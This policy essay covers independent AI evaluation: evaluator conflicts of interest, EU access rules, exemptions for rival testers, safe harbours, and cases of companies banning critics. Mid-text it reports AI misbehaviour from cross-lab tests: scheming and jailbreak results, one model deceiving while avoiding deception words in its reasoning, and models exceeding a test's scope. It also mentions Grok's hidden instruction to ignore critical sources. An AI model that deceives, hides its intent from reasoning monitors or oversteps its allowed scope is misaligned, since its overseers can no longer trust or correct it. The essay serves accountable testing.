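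Questions about shares should cover those held by a researcher's household and those kept from an old job, which people can hold for years. For consulting fees, grants and free credits, the amount matters less than how much the researcher depends on it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A university lab that ran all its research on $200,000 a year of a developer's credits (an invented figure) would lose far more if the credits stopped than a team that spent them on the evaluation itself, even if the lab never received cash.

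Evaluators may also sell products. Apollo Research promotes one called Watcher on its website, and Transluce's *Governance* page links to Docent, its tool for analysing how AI agents behave. A company that sells monitoring tools could gain from finding that a developer's monitoring is poor, or from pleasing a developer that might buy the tools. Transluce published the terms of its OpenAI pilot, including pay, computing costs and the use of its own tools, but did not say whether OpenAI is a Docent customer, which would be easy to disclose.

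The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is stricter about business ties. It says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition at Anthropic, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

Some critics also count ties to donors and friends as conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities, to the organisations that evaluate those companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of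 its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

A rule that strict would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. METR uses a more practical test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This test can distinguish a close friendship with the head of a safety team from a casual acquaintance. But METR applies the test to itself, so an outsider should check the answers.

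### Matching the response to the danger

The mildest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. RUSI (2026), a London think tank, states in its report on secure access to AI models that Google supported the project. Readers can then look more closely at any passage that favors Google, but disclosure doesn't prevent leaks.

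Recusal removes a person from one topic or decision. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations use recusal when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a drug company may discuss recommendations that affect the company but may not vote on them. The same rule applies to experts with ties to companies that make competing products. In AI, recusal prevents leaks only if the person also loses access to the confidential material.

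| Response | Effect on bias | Effect on leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for it | None |
| Recusal from a topic | Strong for that topic | Strong only if access ends too |
| Separate team | Weak if the whole organisation depends on one funder | Strong if the teams share no files or staff |
| Delay before a new job | Helps if it covers jobs at the developer | Helps, because secrets go out of date |
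| Exclusion | Removes it | Prevents it, but loses the researcher's skill |

A waiting period before a researcher's next job can protect the developer or the public, depending on which employers it covers. If the researcher must wait a year before joining a rival, the developer's secrets lose some of their value before she starts. For example, a secret that loses half its value every six months (an invented rate) keeps a quarter of it after a year. If she must also wait a year before joining the developer she evaluated, she has less reason to please it. A developer that writes the rule alone will probably consider only moves to rivals.

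Delays also make it harder for evaluators to recruit staff, since few people want to give up a year of job offers. Evaluators could pay staff during the wait, but they would need funding to do so. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund makes evaluators less dependent on any one developer, though it could still leave them dependent on the industry.

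### The European rule for platform researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers get data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which has applied since 29 October 2025, according to Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

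A national regulator checks these conditions, so the platform does not choose who studies it. This is normally the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is Ireland for many large platforms. The regulator has 80 working days to approve an application or explain why it cannot.

The check on independence is fairly light. Each researcher declares that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project, and under the regulation that declaration is sufficient evidence. The wording covers money from both the platform and its competitors. The funding rules require more detail, including who is paying, how much and for how long, and whether any grant applications are pending.

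If a platform objects that access would expose its trade secrets, the regulator can change how the researchers get the data. It might require them to use a secure system that gives each person a separate login and records what they open. The European Commission says commercial considerations should not automatically lead to refusal. The regulator may consult outside experts, but those experts can't have ties to the researchers or the platform. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator doesn't have to take part.

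These rules cover platform data, not AI models as such. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, from July 2025, lists 19 companies and services, including Google, Meta and X but no stand-alone chatbot. A researcher might ask X how posts by Grok spread on its platform, but could not use Article 40 to demand Grok's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

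Access to models comes under a different law, the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed a draft rule that would give these evaluators access to model weights and everything the developer's own employees can see. The rule would not let university researchers apply for access on their own initiative.

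Developers could still borrow two ideas from the platform rules. An outsider would decide who is independent, and a developer worried about secrets would try changing the form of access before refusing it. Developers would need to answer applications faster, though. Under the platform rules, a researcher who applied on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 in June could have waited until the end of September for an answer.

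### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now write their own conflict-of-interest rules for embedded evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR staff received employee-like access at Anthropic on those terms in October 2026. METR had already begun assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

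In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The evaluators have negotiated some rights to tell readers what is missing:

| Evaluator and host | What the host can keep back | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
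| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |

Apollo also accepted a restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, that bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish employees' complaints. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager ignored a failed test. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm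 something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Evaluators remember what they saw inside a company even if it is redacted from what they publish. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, it plans to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. A METR researcher who learned at Anthropic how to fix a training fault might then see OpenAI struggling with the same fault. She could give away the secret just by asking whether OpenAI had tried a certain setting.

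In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information. The safest arrangement would be a separate team for each company, with separate computers and no shared notes. But that requires more people and loses some of the benefit of having one evaluator work with several developers. A workable compromise would be to let one or two senior people read both teams' findings, as long as they never advise either company on training. They could notice a problem that both developers had missed, without passing one developer's solutions to the other.

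Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so an OpenAI rival may own part of a company that now works inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not prohibit a rival from controlling an evaluator. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI reportedly wanted to buy the company.

Goodfire will use its own software to study the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but welcomes it. That seems right, because Goodfire doesn't need to be independent to be useful to OpenAI, which can judge for itself whether the advice helps. But outsiders should give less weight to anything Goodfire publishes about the safety of OpenAI's models than to similar findings from an evaluator with fewer ties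 to OpenAI.

### An academic with a part-time job at a rival

Suppose a university lecturer wants to test whether a developer's model lies about work it has not finished. She also works one day a week for a rival, helping to train reasoning models. She can run the test through the ordinary API, but she also asks for raw reasoning traces, which might show whether the model knew its report was false.

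The developer sends a researcher's application to an outside reviewer, who asks about her ties. A rival developer pays her $40,000 a year and has promised her shares. Her university lab also uses $60,000 a year of free credits from the developer whose model she wants to test. Her ties to the rival could bias her against the model, and the credits could bias her in its favor. The reviewer can't assume that these biases cancel out.

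To deal with bias, the reviewer asks the lecturer to publish both ties and to finalize her 2,000 questions and her definition of a lie before she begins. A colleague with no ties to either company then marks 200 of the answers without seeing her marks. If the lecturer finds lies in 12% of those answers and the colleague in 7%, they publish both figures and the answers they disagree about.

Preventing leaks requires a different solution. The researcher could use the raw traces in her job at the rival, and she can't be expected to forget them while she is there. The reviewer therefore bars her from reading them. Instead, a researcher in her group who has no ties to the rival reads them on the developer's servers and tells her only whether each one shows that the model knew its report was false. He agrees not to join a rival for six months. The developer may redact passages from the traces,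 but it may not change the counts.

If the lecturer insists on reading the traces herself, the developer can reasonably refuse while she works for the rival. It should still let her run the test through the ordinary API, where she would learn no more than any other customer and other researchers could repeat her test. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

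## Keeping evaluation open to competitors and independent researchers

A lecturer with a part-time job at a rival can still test a model through the ordinary API, but the rival's own safety team may lose its account, as OpenAI's engineers lost their Anthropic accounts. A developer can avoid this with an evaluation exemption, which lets an otherwise excluded party test a model for safety or compare its performance while the ban on copying stays in force.

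### Why let a competitor test?

Competitors often have the best testers. Their staff know how AI models are trained, have already built tests for their own, and can pay for the computing power. They also gain from finding faults in a rival's model, whereas an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the developer may not.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, found that when ChatGPT was told to repeat one word forever, it sometimes began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of requests. They told OpenAI about the fault and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

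Some of the same researchers went further in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which showed how to recover one layer of a commercial model from the word probabilities its API returned. This is close to what bans on reverse engineering are meant to stop. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layer's weights, checked the result with OpenAI, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards. OpenAI's approval was in effect an evaluation exemption for a single project, and it let a competitor's staff report a weakness that someone trying to copy the model could have used.

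The main objection is that competitors can also use test results to develop their own products. If a rival learns that Claude refuses too many factual questions, its engineers know where to compete and its sales staff can cite the finding to customers. A competitor may also exaggerate the faults it finds.

Exaggerated results are fairly easy to deal with, because the tester can publish its questions and let others repeat the test. A rival could also use the results to develop its own product, but customers benefit if it fixes the same fault in its own model. A developer that wants to prevent copying should care much more about how its model's answers are used than about the test scores.

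### The 2025 tests

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company gave the other access to an unreleased model.

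OpenAI compared the Claude models with its own:

| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Both companies' reasoning models resisted most; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse |
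| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and other facts, without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 answered far more often and made more errors |
| Scheming, such as lying or secretly underperforming | 13 simulated tasks, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

OpenAI also read the models' reasoning in some of the scheming runs. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this down, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with deception even as it deceived. Scores alone would not have revealed this difference, which matters for catching dishonest models by reading their reasoning.

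Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse than o3 did, including requests for detailed drug-synthesis instructions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic judged o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. Neither company found any of the models seriously misaligned.

The companies used the tests for more than making each other look bad. For example, OpenAI reported that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Each company knew the other was about to publish too, which probably encouraged restraint.

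But the comparisons were rough. OpenAI had designed nearly all of the scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models, so the tasks could easily miss a weakness specific to Claude. When OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak answers, they found that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so Anthropic's findings described older models.

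The exercise is only modest evidence that a rival finds problems a developer would miss. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered some unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, that its own tests did not prioritise. Most of the other lessons OpenAI listed confirmed weaknesses it was already working on.

### A second round that fell through

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued at the time that such cooperation was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The two companies tried again and came close to an agreement in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, according to 华尔街见闻's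 *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Both sides promised not to keep the other's data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage and then ended for unknown reasons. No second round seems to have taken place by early December 2026.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The first is that a tester that can query a model gets outputs it could use to distil the model, and learns where its safeguards fail. The second is legal liability. If a rival warns a developer in writing about a fault and the developer releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. The first obstacle seems weaker here, because the deal covered only models already on sale and barred the companies from keeping data. The second could make a company's lawyers prefer not to know about a fault, which is a good reason not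 to leave testing to invitations that either side can withdraw.

### Safe harbours for everyone else

A graduate student cannot negotiate a contract with OpenAI. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two public promises instead. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

A developer would make a legal promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting faults, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The technical promise is just as important, because a developer can end a project without suing by closing an account. One of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes from films.

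If a developer promised never to suspend researchers' accounts, people trying to copy its models would soon claim to be researchers. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that an independent party could review suspensions. Programmes that give researchers free credits don't solve the problem, because the developer chooses who gets them.

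*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, adds a proposal for reporting faults. Testers would use a standard form, and developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of fault and include safe-harbour terms. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

Researchers need these promises because the law gives them little protection. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

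Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if the tester reported the results properly, but did not explicitly promise legal protection. Anthropic has paid people who get past its safeguards, under the rules of particular programmes. Google started a reward programme for AI faults in October 2025, but jailbreaks do not qualify. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that any company can adopt. By late 2026, no leading developer seems to have promised both legal protection and an independent review of suspended accounts.

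Longpre's two proposals are not mainly about competing-model clauses. They are clearly meant to protect someone who tricks a model into giving dangerous advice. They less clearly cover a university group that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers and publishes it, and a rival's employee would have to convince the developer that the test was in good faith. An evaluation exemption has to address these cases directly.

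### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most developers' own promises. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

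After releasing such a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, where these exist, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement does not apply if the model is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or safer. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It may not train on the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without their permission, which helps evaluators who need to keep a test secret.

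The code also forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting faults, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases.

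This is close to a safe harbour, but only for evaluators the developer has accepted. A signatory could reject a rival's safety team because it isn't independent, or a hobbyist because she has no relevant track record. The code also doesn't list training on outputs as a reason for an evaluator to lose this protection, so a developer that wants to forbid it should say so in the access agreement.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A fixed time limit on the companies' review is useful here because an evaluator who knows she can publish after 30 business days has less reason to soften a finding to get it approved.

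### Choosing the restrictions

Six restrictions can keep an evaluation exemption from becoming a way to copy the model. Each also prevents some honest research.

| Restriction | Copying risk it removes | Research it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes only | Openly collecting training data; little help against someone who lies | Open-ended searches for faults nobody expected |
| A limit on requests | Collection on a large scale | Measuring rare faults; long tasks with many steps |
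| No training on the data | Distillation by the tester | Studies of what a student model inherits |
| A deletion date | Reuse years later, or by a company that buys the tester | Rechecking results after the developer retires the model |
| A limit on published outputs | Distillation by strangers who never accepted the terms | Full reanalysis by readers |
| Testing through a third party | Any handling of outputs by the rival | Following up a surprising answer at once |

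A request limit is the hardest of these to set. If a fault appears in a share r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 25,000 requests, a tester has about a 92% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000, the chance falls to 22%. The rarer fault would still occur about 1,000 times a day in a product with a hundred million daily conversations.

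Long tasks use up a request limit even faster. OpenAI's scheming test needed 1,300 runs for each model. If each run took 50 steps (an invented figure), the test would use 65,000 requests, but someone trying to copy the model would get only 1,300 completed tasks from it. For this kind of test, a limit on tasks therefore makes more sense than a limit on requests.

Developers say that hiding reasoning traces makes distillation less effective. Outsiders can check this only by distilling the model themselves, which a ban on training prevents. An exemption can allow this test if the student model is small and the researchers delete it afterwards. Others then can't inspect the student model, but they can repeat the experiment.

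OpenAI discovered its grading errors because it still had the answers and people read them. If a tester has to delete everything on the day she publishes, nobody can find such errors later. An independent archive could keep a copy and let researchers check it there.

Sending tests through a third party gives the strongest protection against copying. Government institutes already do this kind of work. The US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes. In July 2026 the UK institute began a cybersecurity test of models from OpenAI and another developer, and some of the models went beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 such incidents involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest the other developer's models. OpenAI could therefore learn how it compared with a rival without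 seeing the rival's outputs.

But an institute has limited staff and its own priorities, so it may not want to run a rival's unusual test. Private evaluators can help, but they need to be free to work with several developers. The companies have considered forbidding evaluators to work for rival labs at the same time, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters' story. Such a rule would reduce leaks, but it would also stop organisations like METR from working with rival labs at the same time. METR published reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic within five days of each other in October 2025.

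Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could write common rules for testing, but smaller rivals would have reason to distrust an exemption run by three companies they compete with.

Developers can also share their tests instead of their models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. OpenAI could run Petri on its own models without Anthropic seeing any outputs. This removes the risk of copying, but the public has to trust OpenAI to report the results.

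### A model exemption

The rules below are meant to keep most of the protection while preventing less of the research. In them, "we" means the developer, and "the reviewer" means an outside body, such as a group of universities, that the developer cannot dismiss over a single decision.

1. Anyone may test our released models for safety, security, honesty or performance, and may publish the results. This includes our competitors.
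2. You may use your findings to improve your own models. You may not train a model on our outputs or have our model grade a model in training. The reviewer may allow a small test model that you delete after the study.
3. Use one account for each project. You may send 25,000 requests a month without telling anyone. If you need more, send the reviewer a short plan. The reviewer will answer within ten working days and set a limit that fits it.
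4. Do not give the outputs to people who train commercial or public models. Delete them a year after you publish, and leave a copy in the reviewer's archive.
5. You may publish all your questions and scores, and up to 1,000 outputs. The reviewer may allow more.
6. Tell us about a dangerous fault 30 working days before you publish it. We can't delay you longer unless the reviewer agrees.
7. If you follow these rules, we will not sue you or close your account because of your tests or findings. If we suspect copying, we may slow your account while the reviewer decides.

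### Three applicants

Suppose a rival's safety team wants to run the 13 scheming tasks 100 times each, and the reviewer approves its plan for 1,300 runs. The team finds that the developer's model lies about unfinished work in 8% of runs, compared with 11% for the rival's own model. The rival's engineers change their training to lower their model's rate. The second rule allows this, and the developer loses a small advantage in honesty that it would have been odd to protect. If the team gave those engineers the 1,300 transcripts, it would break the fourth rule, and access logs would help show the breach. The damage would be small, because DeepSeek used hundreds of times as many examples to train its small R1 models.

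The first rule applies to "anyone", which would include Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic refuses to serve. A developer that won't give such a company an account could have the reviewer run the company's tests and return only the scores. The company's safety team then couldn't read the model's answers, so it might learn that the model lies but not how.

An open-model laboratory is a harder case. Suppose five people there build a public language model and want to compare it with the developer's model on 10,000 questions, publish every answer, and train their next model on the best ones. The exemption allows the comparison but forbids the training. It also limits them to publishing 1,000 answers, since anyone could train on a public file of all 10,000. Other researchers can check the remaining 9,000 in the archive.

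The fourth rule is harder for the laboratory to follow, because the same five people test and train models. The reviewer could let two of them handle the outputs and keep those two away from training data until the study ends. That would be a real burden for such a small group, and the laboratory might reasonably decide to compare only downloadable models. It could also ask the developer for permission to train, but it would have to do so outside the exemption.

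The third applicant is an unaffiliated tester who works under a pseudonym. She notices that the model sometimes prints a stranger's phone number when asked to repeat a word, so she sends 3,000 variations of the request from her own account, and the developer's detector flags her. She doesn't need a plan for so few requests, and the seventh rule lets the developer slow her account but not close it. She gives her real name to the reviewer, who sees that she has saved a few hundred phone numbers and no general answers useful for training a model. The reviewer clears her and asks her to remove the numbers from anything she publishes.

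A copier could give the same explanation. If it opened 1,000 accounts and sent 25,000 requests a month from each, it would get 25 million answers a month. Under the rule of one account per project, it would lose its protection as soon as the developer linked the accounts. It could still give the reviewer 1,000 false names, so the reviewer would have to check identities and ask for evidence of a real study, such as a list of questions or a draft of the findings, which the night-time tester could supply in an afternoon.

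## How to tell a screen against copying from the exclusion of critics

When a company closes the account of someone who has been testing its product, it can usually cite a rule the tester broke. That rule may be the real reason or a pretext for removing a critic. Four disputes between 2021 and 2024 left enough evidence to compare the two explanations. Two involve social networks, which have faced this problem longer than AI developers have.

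### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University were studying which political ads Facebook showed to whom. Volunteers installed the team's browser extension, Ad Observer, which recorded the ads they saw and how advertisers had targeted them. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to the platform. According to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*, Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and scraped usernames and links to people's profiles. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* reports that Facebook also shut down the account of a lead engineer.

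Facebook said it had made the suspensions under a privacy programme required by its settlement with the FTC. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Silicon UK's *Regulator ‘Disappointed’ With Facebook Over NYU Fracas* reported that Facebook had by then conceded that the settlement did not itself force the suspensions.

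Other evidence counted against Facebook. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension and said Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water", according to The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021). The team had also embarrassed Facebook. Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, told followers that the team had found systemic flaws in Facebook's public ad archive and misinformation in political ads, the news site Verdict reported.

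But according to *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up* (Edelman, 2021), Facebook had repeatedly warned the team to stop, and said it had spent months trying to give three of the researchers data in another way. The FTC settlement had followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, so Facebook had reason to be strict with academics. It doesn't seem to have restored the accounts.

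### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In February 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, reported that Twitter could earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated. CCDH had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public tweets, although Twitter's terms banned scraping. Twitter, by then renamed X, sued CCDH in July. It also complained that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to search X data through Brandwatch, an analytics company.

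In *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument by X's lawyers that the case was about data security. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. The tweets were public, so collecting them revealed no private information, and they were too few to burden X's servers. In its complaint, X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising, but the advertisers had left because of what CCDH published. X didn't mention the cost of investigating the scraping until the hearing.

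Breyer dismissed the case, mostly under a Californian law against lawsuits that punish speech. X appealed. The digital-rights group EFF and others argued in a brief that California voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest (EFF, 2024). The appeal had been heard by October 2026, and the judges seemed sceptical of X's claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. They don't seem to have ruled by early December.

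Other researchers can't rely too heavily on this decision. In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, law professor Goldman welcomed the result but doubted parts of the contract reasoning. Goldman thought the decision felt like "a one-off" and wondered whether another judge would reach the same conclusion on different facts.

### Midjourney and Reid Southen

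Reid Southen, the film artist who later helped write the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, found in December 2023 that Midjourney's latest image generator would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to his collaborator Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. Southen opened three more accounts to continue the tests, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunds.

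In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen report finding hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks. They write that the single word "screencap" was enough to produce images that closely resembled film frames. Shortly before Christmas, Midjourney added a term that forbade users to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property, with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties.

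Midjourney doesn't seem to have explained the bans publicly, and this account comes from two people with a grievance. Still, fear of copying is an unlikely explanation, because a few hundred images would be of little use for training a rival. Midjourney had a more obvious motive, since film studios could use the images as evidence against it. (Disney and Universal did sue it for copyright infringement in June 2025.)

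Midjourney has also acted against what looked like real copying. In March 2024, it accused several paid accounts, which it linked to an employee of its rival Stability AI, of being used to collect prompts and images on a massive scale. The bot activity had disrupted the service for about 24 hours. Midjourney then banned everyone who worked at Stability AI, according to Shotkit's *Rampant Scraper Midjourney Bans Rival AI Firm For Scraping MJ Images*. But Midjourney has also banned another tester besides Southen. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* describes how Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, lost his account shortly after he showed that Midjourney produced nude images nobody had asked for.

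### OpenAI and the o1 warnings

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which showed users only a summary of its reasoning. When some users tried to extract the rest, OpenAI emailed them to say it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that some recipients said they had only used the phrase "reasoning trace", or just the word "reasoning". Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying jailbreaks, also received a warning, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*.

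OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding its models' reasoning from users. It did not want to show them reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies, it wanted to be able to monitor that reasoning, and it cited "competitive advantage". Willison, a software developer, quotes the passage in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* and interprets the last reason as stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. The campaign to obtain hidden reasoning that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026 suggests that this worry was sincere.

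The reports describe warnings rather than confirmed bans. OpenAI relaxed its position somewhat in February 2025 by showing more of a later model's reasoning, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Researchers' complaints had not persuaded OpenAI to do this, but competition from DeepSeek may have, since DeepSeek had released R1, which displayed its reasoning in full, a few weeks earlier.

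### Few documented cases since 2025

Researchers and journalists have documented few cases from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI developer cut off someone for criticising its model. The well-known cut-offs of those years involved rivals and companies that rivals owned or might buy. In a November 2026 overview, Hetzscholdt calls it unproven that developers routinely identify critical organisations and secretly give them worse service. Hetzscholdt adds that METR found frequent refusals on a few AI-research tasks that month, but no meaningful instances of deliberate underperformance. METR acknowledged that its methods could miss sophisticated behaviour.

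A company can also obstruct criticism without excluding anyone. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering leader blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. A journalist could still use Grok to investigate its owner, but would have received a distorted answer.

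The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that developers tolerate their critics. Southen had a public following and a famous collaborator, but a student who loses her account halfway through a project may assume that an error in the developer's software caused it, and there is no public register where she could report the loss.

### Seven questions

An outsider who wants to judge an exclusion can start with these questions:

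1. Does the rule target what people do, or who they are?
2. Is there evidence of copying?
3. Does the developer treat favourable and critical users alike?
4. Did the exclusion follow criticism?
5. Could the developer have used a narrower measure?
6. Can the people affected see the restriction?
7. Can someone outside the developer check the decision?

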